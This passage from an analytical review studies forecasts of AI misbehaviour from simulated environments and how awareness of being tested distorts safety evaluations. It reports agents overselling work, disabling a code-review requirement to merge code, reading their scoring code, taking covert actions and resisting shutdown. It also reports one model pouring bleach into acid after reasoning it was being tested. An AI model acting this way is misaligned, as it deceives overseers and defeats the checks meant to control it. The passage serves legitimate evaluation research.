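OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) repeats the same-model comparison with GPT-5.5, after significant changes to the simulation. For disallowed content, the median environment error was a factor of 1.2, and chance could explain most of the errors. For misaligned behaviour, the median was 1.5, and several categories had errors too large to be explained by chance. The simulated environment therefore now seems close to realistic for disallowed content, but less so for misaligned behaviour, which involves tools more often. This fits the second explanation, but only loosely, because misaligned behaviour also includes categories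 that need no tools, such as presenting uncertain information as certain, and the grader judges these partly from the model's reasoning.

A direct test would hold the software fixed and change only the tool outputs. GPT-5.4 could continue its own ChatGPT conversations twice, once with a crude tool simulator and once with a good one, and the researchers could compare both misbehaviour rates with the real rate. The paper's experiments on the simulator's individual aids measured how often a judge mistook simulated coding runs for real ones, not how much misbehaviour rates changed. Unrealistic tool outputs could plausibly be the main obstacle to better forecasts, especially for agents that make hundreds of tool calls, but the ChatGPT errors are weak evidence for this.

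### Forecasts for later models

In April 2026, OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* and warned that the estimates sometimes had significant biases. In July, it reported that it could not fairly check them against the model's real traffic because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. GPT-5.4 was therefore still the newest model whose ChatGPT forecasts OpenAI had compared with real rates category by category.

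The April card estimated about 56 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.5. The July card estimated 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no significant difference between the two models in that category. Most of the sixfold gap between the estimates must therefore come from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment rather than from the models' behaviour. A forecast can be checked only if the developer keeps the old measurement method and reuses it after release.

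For Sol, OpenAI compared one simulation with another so that errors common to both would cancel. Judging by the GPT-5.4 data, this seems to help somewhat. GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000 in simulation, but its real rate was 56.0. GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 3% lower, at 36.5. Applying that 3% fall to GPT-5.2's real rate gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, much closer to its eventual real rate of 63.4 than the raw forecast of 36.5. But the same correction makes the forecast for sexual content worse, lowering it from 92.1 to 81.4 when the real rate was 110.2.

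In the July card, OpenAI predicted that Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent completed work about 30% less often. OpenAI treated a change as significant if it would arise by chance less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing many categories. With around 20 categories, even identical models would show up to two such changes on average.

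The simulation of Sol also contained no calculator hacking. This is weak evidence that Sol avoids the behaviour, because the GPT-5.4 simulation barely detected it when it was common. Trusting the zero would require running an older model with a known rate of calculator hacking through the same environment and finding about the same rate.

### What better tools would not fix

Even with perfect tool outputs, the conversations can be out of date. The GPT-5.4 forecasts used conversations from December and January to predict behaviour between 12 and 26 March. Williams and colleagues found that the weekly rate of a typical category varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Some of the variation within a deployment came from changes to the system prompt. The researchers now think they should probably have used only the most recent conversations.

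New products are harder to test using earlier conversations. If OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to users' bank accounts, no earlier conversation would contain a request to move money. Even a perfect simulation of the bank would not help, because the model would have no reason to call it.

The method also cannot forecast rare failures. The researchers had registered a third hypothesis, that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's traffic at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or higher. They found none in the 700,000 conversations. That rate would produce about 20 cases, and they assumed that their search would find any behaviour that occurred at least 10 times. This assumption is hard to check. Their search of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is a single, fairly common behaviour, and they ran the search in hindsight.

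Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. Suppose 1% of conversations let the model delete data, and it does so wrongly in one in 100,000 of those conversations, or one in 10 million overall. A uniform sample of a million conversations would probably contain no case, but a million drawn only from the risky 1% should contain about ten. Multiplying the rate in the risky sample by 0.01 gives the correct overall rate, as long as the failures occur only in conversations identified as risky.

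Grading errors affect a forecast differently, because they can make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 20 of every 100,000 harmless responses, and the true rate of misbehaviour after release is 10 per 100,000. The measured rate after release would be about 30. A simulation in which the model never misbehaves would still give a forecast of 20, too low by a factor of only 1.5. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but its false alarms raise both rates and make the forecast seem closer to the real rate.

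Fabricated facts may be an example of this. OpenAI warned in the GPT-5.5 card that removing personal details from conversations could cause false alarms in this category, possibly more for one model than for another. In the July card it added that the grader for this category is known to be less precise. This category also contributed most to the simulation's poor result in the comparison with the previous rate, so that result may partly reflect the grader.

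Graders also miss some misbehaviour. According to the GPT-5.5 card, the monitor that OpenAI used for internal coding runs caught 97.6% of severe cases in a test on 21 real transcripts. When researchers removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, to simulate a kind of misbehaviour nobody had anticipated, it still rated 95% of severe cases as at least moderately serious, but it rated fewer than half of them as severe. A forecast based on such a monitor could therefore greatly underestimate new types of severe misbehaviour, however realistic the tools were.

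### Public conversations with little tool use

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public set of conversations people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They resampled 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

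Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and looked at where it fails. In the six categories they considered most relevant to agents, including lying about tools, calculator hacking and misrepresenting completed work, errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. A few extreme misses probably account for most of that figure, since the paper reports an average error of only 3.6 for misaligned behaviour as a whole. The difference was still statistically significant by a measure that allows for small counts.

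OpenAI used the same software to measure the WildChat rates and the real ones, so this failure most likely came from the conversations themselves. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, which gives the model no tool output to misreport. Better simulated tools would hardly help here, but a public collection of long agent sessions might help a lot.

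WildChat conversations were enough to provoke calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the one in real use. Old chats can therefore reveal a failure that no model had when people wrote them, as long as they include the right sort of request. Outsiders also can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average forecast error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

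Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each response was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two methods ranked 53 of 55 pairs in the same order. This close agreement is odd because the WildChat conversations are short and ordinary, while Petri uses invented high-stakes scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour in high-stakes situations, or that Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary failures such as complying too readily. If the second explanation is right, a good overall Petri score is weaker evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour than its scenarios suggest.

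### Checking agent forecasts against real coding sessions

For coding agents, the published evidence that simulated misbehaviour rates match real ones comes from OpenAI's own traffic, graded by OpenAI's own monitor. An outside check would need real sessions that anyone can inspect and a grader that anyone can run. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, provides much of this. It examines about 8,600 real sessions, some from SWE-chat, a public collection of people's work with coding agents, and the rest from Transluce's own staff.

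It measured two behaviours, overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means leaving the user with a better impression of the work than the evidence supports, for example by reporting that tests passed when the agent never ran them. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the agent's work without permission. In one session, an agent needed a reviewer's approval to merge its code into the main version of a project. The agent switched off the requirement, merged the code and switched the requirement back on.

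Opus 5 graded every session against detailed rules, which Transluce published in full. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each verdict of severe misbehaviour, to remove false alarms. The table shows the share of sessions with each behaviour.

| Behaviour | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce staff, all cases | Transluce staff, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
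| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

With the same grader and the same rules, monitor evasion was 21 times as common in one group of sessions as in the other. This gap is as large as the worst forecasting error in the ChatGPT study, although no tools were simulated. The groups may have used different models, and many sessions contain no review process for an agent to evade. One user accounted for 41 severe cases, almost half the total, possibly because they had given the agent explicit rules about code review. Without those cases, the severe rate on SWE-chat would be about 1.1%.

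These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's internal rate of about 0.01% for severe misbehaviour, because OpenAI graded only the agent's final turn, defined "severe" differently and studied different models and users. The figures also can't be used to rank the models in SWE-chat, because people chose different models for different work. Transluce notes that a fair comparison would require replaying the same tasks with each agent, and hopes that others will build realistic environments for this.

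Such a replay could also test the environment. A tester could cut the SWE-chat sessions at a user's message, have the model that did the work continue from there with simulated tools, and grade the original and simulated versions by Transluce's rules. Any difference in the rates beyond chance would be environment error, measured on public data. The 1.9% rate corresponds to about 95 sessions. With that many cases in each version, and if the sessions were independent, the tester could detect an environment that changed the rate of severe monitor evasion by a factor of about 1.3. In practice the test would be less sensitive, because so many of the cases come from one user's projects. The tester would also have to recover the state of each project, because a simulator that left out that user's review rules would remove the checks that the agents had evaded.

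## Whether a more realistic environment changes how a model behaves

An artificial environment can distort the measured rate of misbehaviour by letting the model tell that it is being tested, or by changing what the model has a chance to do. Testers mostly worry about the first problem, and their argument has five steps.

1. Artificial tool outputs contain signs that the situation is a test.
2. The model notices them.
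3. It behaves differently as a result.
4. It behaves better than it would in real use.
5. The test therefore understates the risk of releasing the model.

Making an environment more realistic has raised measured misbehaviour in some studies and lowered it in others. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 hacked its tests.

Suppose a model recognises the test in a share *a* of its runs and misbehaves in a share *r*<sub>1</sub> of those. Let *r*<sub>0</sub> be the share of the same runs in which it would have misbehaved without recognising the test. If the model never suspects a test in real use, and nothing else differs, the test understates the real rate by

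*a*(*r*<sub>0</sub> − *r*<sub>1</sub>).

For example, if *a* is 30%, *r*<sub>0</sub> is 10% and *r*<sub>1</sub> is 2%, the measured rate is 2.4 percentage points too low. If *a* is zero, the test is accurate no matter how strongly the model would have reacted. If *r*<sub>1</sub> is larger than *r*<sub>0</sub>, the test overstates the risk.

Nobody can observe *r*<sub>0</sub> directly, because the model has already recognised the test in those runs. Comparing those runs with the rest can mislead, because the situations that make a model suspicious may also be ones in which it would be careful anyway. To measure the effect of awareness, researchers have to change the model's awareness and keep everything else the same.

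### What gives a test away

The largest published comparison of test awareness in real and simulated use is by Williams and colleagues. They compared GPT-5.2's real ChatGPT conversations with conventional evaluations and with resampled conversations, in which GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own deployment. They asked a detector whether each trajectory was a test, and they used monitors to search the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for metagaming. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's own story, such as how a grader will score the answer. The table shows the percentage of trajectories with each sign of awareness.

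| Trajectories | Detector calls it a test | Model mentions an alignment test | Model metagames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Resampled ChatGPT conversations | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests of reward hacking | 100 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-bench | 100 | 0 | 29.06 |
| MonorepoBench, a private coding test | 99.51 | 0 | 16.91 |

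Each of the first two rows covers more than 220,000 conversations, so even the small differences between them are larger than chance would produce. The differences are harmless, though, because the resampled conversations showed slightly fewer signs of awareness than the real ones.

The second row also limits how much stated awareness could have mattered. If the model changed its behaviour only in the 7 responses per 100,000 that mentioned an alignment test, awareness could have hidden at most 7 cases of any kind of misbehaviour per 100,000. The forecast of calculator hacking for GPT-5.4 was too low by more than 33 per 100,000. Unless GPT-5.4 was much more aware of being tested than GPT-5.2, or adjusted its behaviour without mentioning a test, something else must have caused most of that error.

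The comparison is much weaker evidence about tool outputs. It used ChatGPT traffic, which contains far fewer tool calls than coding work, and the detector mostly identified the conventional evaluations by the format of the task. In OpenAI's simulated coding runs, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested far more often than the reasoning in the original traffic did. Faulty outputs can make a model suspicious, as the frozen clocks in Habdank's lunar habitat did.

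A task can also reveal that it is a test even when nothing is obviously wrong with the environment. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested whether models would carry out an ordinary instruction that the surroundings made dangerous, such as putting a knife down when the only free space is a child's toy box. Each of the eleven tasks was run in six settings, which ranged from a simple question about an imagined robot to controlling a simulated robot arm and seeing the scene through camera images.

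The images weren't photorealistic, yet the models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated. The order of events made them more suspicious. In early versions of the benchmark, the hazard appeared immediately and models often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks before each hazardous one. In the final version, judging by their visible reasoning, models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of episodes that asked for a single answer and 6% of those in which they acted step by step.

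Evaluators already treat a model's awareness of being tested as a reason to distrust their results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test. Declining was sensible if the model behaved differently because it suspected a test, but frequent remarks about being tested don't show that it did.

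### Whether the model acts on what it notices

A model can respond to signs of a test without recognising that it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model's behaviour can come to depend on such signs. In the first, which the paper calls fragility, the model has learned habits that fit the regular features of evaluations and don't carry over to other situations. In the second, strategic dependence, the model uses the signs to pursue different objectives in different settings.

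A coding agent might learn from thousands of tidy exercises that "40 passed" means the job is done, then miss something important on a real server, where the same line appears among warnings. Another agent might leave a bank's access key alone because it suspects that someone is watching. Both behave differently with realistic outputs, but only the second is trying to look good. Fragility like the first agent's can make behaviour better or worse, so a change in behaviour when outputs become more realistic isn't enough to show that the model was gaming the test.

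Published results on awareness and realism seem to conflict. In a system card for Claude Opus, Anthropic reports that suppressing the model's awareness of tests made it misbehave more. In Alt's benchmark, models acted unsafely less often when their reasoning showed suspicion. Li and colleagues surveyed 40 safety benchmarks and found more unsafe behaviour in the more realistic environments. But in Gram, the Gemini audits that Ahlqvist and colleagues cite, measured sabotage fell close to zero as the environments became more realistic and contained fewer nudges. Only the Claude result comes from an experiment that tried to change awareness itself.

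One common way to test whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test is to edit its written reasoning and let it continue. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming, used this method to check an earlier experiment in which they trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. After that training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests, which could account for some of the improvement.

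Editing the model's reasoning supported this concern. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about a test from the reasoning, and less common when they added them. This is direct evidence for the third and fourth steps of the argument. The evidence is imperfect because a sentence about a test may also contain a reason for caution, and deleting it removes both.

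The other method is activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual formula. If *h* is the model's internal state at some layer, the researchers replace it with

*h̃* = *h* + *λv*,

where *v* is a direction that they associate with some concept and *λ* sets the strength. They can steer towards the concept or away from it. A large *λ* has a stronger effect, but it can also push the model so far from its normal state that it produces random text.

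Anthropic steered Claude Opus in this way, so its result also comes from an intervention. The model had misbehaved less often in runs where it mentioned a test, and it misbehaved more when steering made such mentions rarer. But we don't know what else the steering changed, because a direction that seems to represent awareness may also affect other traits.

Experiments on GPT-OSS-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, show that test awareness is hard to separate from sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, steering the model towards sycophancy made it more aware of tests by about as much as steering it towards scheming did. Fine-tuning models to be more sycophantic also made them more aware. Suppressing awareness might therefore make a model less eager to please, and that could change its behaviour.

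In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B to be more aware that it was being tested reduced its measured rate of self-preservation from 56.7% to 39.9%. Suppressing that awareness left the rate nearly unchanged, probably because the unsteered model had little awareness to suppress. Only 0.8% of its responses contained words associated with awareness. In the formula above, *r*<sub>1</sub> was lower than *r*<sub>0</sub>, but *a* was close to zero. The model would have behaved better if it had noticed the test, but it rarely did, so the test may have understated its self-preservation only slightly.

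The effect is also too large to come only from responses that mentioned a test. Increasing awareness raised the share of these responses only to 5.2%, yet self-preservation fell by 16.8 points. These responses could account for at most about 5 points of the fall, so the rest must have come from unspoken awareness or some other effect of the steering.

Together, these interventions are good evidence for the more limited claim in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) that awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. They don't justify a standard correction that a tester could apply to another model.

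### What kind of test the model suspects

The fourth step assumes that a model will behave well if it recognises a test, but that depends on what the model thinks the test is for. It has a reason to refuse a harmful request if it expects to be graded on good conduct, and a reason to comply if it expects to be graded on following instructions.

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, requests from the FORTRESS dataset and sorted its remarks about tests by type. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. The gap appeared in every steering condition they tried.

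They then took runs in which the model had not mentioned a test and inserted the beginning of a thought about one. Ten of the eleven openings changed compliance in the predicted direction. So the kind of test mentioned in Qwen3-32B's reasoning seems to affect its behaviour, although other models may react less strongly.

The effects of the two kinds of suspicion can cancel out in the overall misbehaviour rate. Suppose a model suspects nothing in 70% of runs and misbehaves in 20% of those. It suspects a safety test in another 20% of runs and misbehaves in 5% of those, and it suspects a puzzle in the remaining 10% and misbehaves in half of those. The overall rate is still 20%, so awareness appears to have no effect. Better tool outputs would raise the rate to 23% if they removed only the suspicion of a safety test, but lower it to 17% if they removed only the suspicion of a puzzle. Zhuang and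 Aranguri warn for this reason that the same percentage reduction in awareness can have quite different effects on behaviour.

One of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's runs in Alt's benchmark shows how hard it can be to predict whether a model will act more or less safely when it believes it is being tested. Following the instruction would have made the robot pour bleach into hydrochloric acid, which releases chlorine gas. The model recognised the danger and wrote that it was in a simulated evaluation, where the correct answer might be to refuse. It then concluded that the expected answer was probably to pour, and had the robot pour the bleach.

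*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on a larger scale. It tested publicly available models in simplified versions of the situations that OpenAI's agents had faced in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The tasks could not be completed by legitimate means. The models often suspected that they were being tested, but many still did things they had no permission to do.

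The models most often suspected that the task tested their honesty, meaning whether they would make up an answer they couldn't obtain. In one set of 64 runs, a model called GLM 5.2 expressed concern about fabricating data in 47. It expressed reservations about hacking in only two, and hacked anyway in both. Perhaps the suspicion made the model more careful only about the behaviour it thought was being tested. These runs can't confirm that explanation, because GLM 5.2 may object more to fabrication than to hacking.

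In another situation, some agents managed to read the code that scored them. They wrongly inferred that it rewarded the behaviour the researchers were trying to detect, and changed what they did accordingly. Slocum and colleagues excluded these runs from their rates. Had they included them, awareness of being tested would have made the models look worse than they were.

Slocum and colleagues think that awareness of being tested probably affected their results but wasn't the main cause of the misbehaviour. They point out that OpenAI's own agents knew during the original incident that they were in a well-known public evaluation. Those agents still carried out a real attack on Hugging Face. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent which recognises a test will stay within the test's limits, or dismiss what it does there as play-acting.

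### Correlations that look like effects

In Alt's benchmark, 24% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's episodes with signs of awareness were unsafe, compared with 39% of its other episodes. The other two open-weight models also had a lower share of unsafe episodes when there were signs of awareness. Alt notes that if this pattern held more generally, simulations would underestimate the danger of real robots, but doubts that awareness systematically influenced the outcomes.

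The settings alone could produce such a gap. Across all six models, 21% of the single-answer episodes were unsafe, compared with 43% of the step-by-step ones, and models suspected a test most often in the single-answer episodes. If awareness had no effect within either group, and there were two single-answer episodes for every step-by-step one, as in the benchmark, 24% of the aware episodes would still be unsafe, compared with 29% of the others. DeepSeek's unsafe rate varied much more than average, from 2% in the simplest setting to 80% in the most elaborate, so the settings could account for much more of its gap.

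An obvious hazard may also prompt both suspicion and refusal. Comparing runs of the same task in the same setting would remove most of these differences, and adding or removing the suspicion in the model's reasoning would be an even better test.

Stated suspicion can't explain most of the rise in unsafe actions either. Models stated suspicion 13 percentage points less often in the step-by-step episodes, so even if every loss of suspicion had turned a safe episode into an unsafe one, the unsafe rate would have risen by only 13 points. From the simplest setting to the most elaborate, the rate rose by 65 points for the three open-weight models, with no measurable rise for the three closed-weight models. Alt suggests that safety training covers conversation much better than step-by-step control, and that the developers of the closed-weight models may have trained them more broadly.

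Correlations are also hard to interpret in self-preservation tests. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate of test awareness, at 42.6%, and a low self-preservation rate of 12.7%. It may have little tendency to protect itself, or it may have hidden a stronger one because it recognised the test. The researchers could not steer Haiku, so they left the question open.

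The comparison between benchmarks is even less like an experiment. Li and colleagues say that benchmarks with more realistic environments consistently have higher rates of unsafe behaviour. They contrast ToolEmu's failure rate of 23.9% with that of OpenAgentSafety, where agents use real software in containers. Those agents acted unsafely in 50–86% of the tasks that gave them an opportunity to, even though the users' requests were harmless.

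Those figures come from different tasks, models and scoring rules, and the ToolEmu figure is for the safest agent it tested. ToolEmu is the only one of the 40 benchmarks whose tool outputs come from a language model, so it can't represent such benchmarks in general. Less faithful benchmarks can also report high rates. In a sandboxed test that the survey covers, Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 97% of trials.

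The survey's own experiments offer a fairer comparison. Li and colleagues ran the same twelve models on two benchmarks of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that tools return. In InjecAgent, which uses a simpler sandbox, the attack never succeeded against ten of the models. In AgentDojo, which runs in containers, it succeeded in 40–100% of cases, depending on the model. The attacks and tasks still differ between the two benchmarks. Oddly, the AgentDojo attack succeeded every time against three of the strongest models, but less often against much weaker ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to real vulnerability, but someone should check the scoring independently.

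They think agents may look safe in crude environments because the agents lack the ability to do harm there, which would explain the pattern across benchmarks without involving awareness. An earlier benchmark's developers called this problem "security by incompetence".

### How outputs change behaviour without giving anything away

An error in a tool output, like the missing warning in bank.yaml, can change an agent's behaviour without raising suspicion, by changing the agent's opportunities, its obstacles or the pressure it is under.

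Taking away the opportunity for a behaviour can almost eliminate it. Li and colleagues describe a scheming benchmark in which removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. A tool simulator that always reported that tool as unavailable could have much the same effect.

Slocum and colleagues deliberately made their environments simpler than OpenAI's, and they think this may have increased the misbehaviour they saw. An agent in a real system can spend hours on legitimate ideas that lead nowhere. In a small copy with the same task and rules but only a few services, it soon runs out of legitimate ideas and is more likely to try the one route it shouldn't take.

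They also had to guess which notes other agents had left in the shared workspace. In one situation the misbehaviour rate depended strongly on those notes, so wrong guesses could give the wrong rate even if every note looked authentic.

A simple model separates the two parts of the problem. Let *p* be the chance that a run contains the situation in which the agent might misbehave, and *m* the chance that the agent misbehaves once it gets there. If it can't misbehave otherwise, the measured rate is

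*r* = *pm*.

Suppose the bank's service is down for a long time in 2% of the payment agent's real runs, and the agent invents a result in 10% of those. It therefore invents results in 0.2% of all real runs. A simulator that never produces an outage gives a rate of zero, and one that produces an outage in 10% of runs gives 1%. The agent behaves the same way each time, but only the first simulator makes it look safer than it is.

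Awareness of the test affects *m*, the chance that the agent misbehaves when tempted, while the content of the outputs can affect both *m* and the chance that the agent reaches the temptation. A more realistic audit can therefore lower the measured rate of misbehaviour. Suppose the agent reaches the temptation in 90% of runs of a crude audit and gives in 10% of the time, for a rate of 9%. A realistic version hides the test well enough to double *m* to 20%, but adds so much routine work that the agent reaches the temptation in only 30% of runs. The rate falls to 6%, although the agent is twice as likely to misbehave when it has the chance. A similar effect may explain why critique refinement raised scores for some models and lowered them for GPT-5.5.

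The Gram result fits the same explanation. Fewer nudges would reduce sabotage even if realism alone had no effect or increased it. The low rate may well be the better guide to ordinary use, where few users push an agent towards sabotage, but testers can't use it to determine the effect of realistic outputs.

A simulator can just as easily change the pressure on an agent by accident. ODCV-Bench, another benchmark in the survey by Li and colleagues, puts agents under pressure to meet a target that conflicts with ethical or legal rules. Some models did worse when they only had an incentive to meet the target than when they were explicitly instructed to meet it. If a simulator rewrote a dashboard so that the target looked nearly met, it would remove much of the pressure, even if every number were plausible.

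Testers can learn more by separately reporting how often runs reach the relevant situation (*p*) and how often the agent misbehaves in those runs (*m*). A change in *p* suggests that the scenario or the tool outputs are responsible. A change in *m* could still come from the agent's awareness of being tested, pressure or the details of the temptation, so finding the cause requires a controlled experiment.

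A tester could give the payment agent four versions of the same job, two with a usable access key and two without. In each pair, one version would have realistic outputs and the other would have harmless but obvious defects, such as a clock that never moves. Comparing the two versions with a key would show whether the defects change how the agent treats the key. Comparing the two realistic versions would show how much of the misbehaviour depends on having the key. The tester could then remove any remarks about a test from the agent's reasoning in the defective version with a key, to see whether suspicion explains the effect of the defects.

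If the agent misused the key in 10% of runs with the defects and 15% without them, the tester would need roughly 700 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 10 to 15 in every 100,000 runs would take nearly 800,000 runs of each. The experiment is therefore practical only in situations that provoke misbehaviour fairly often. To apply the result to rare misbehaviour, the tester would have to assume that the agent reacts to artificial outputs in much the same way in those cases.
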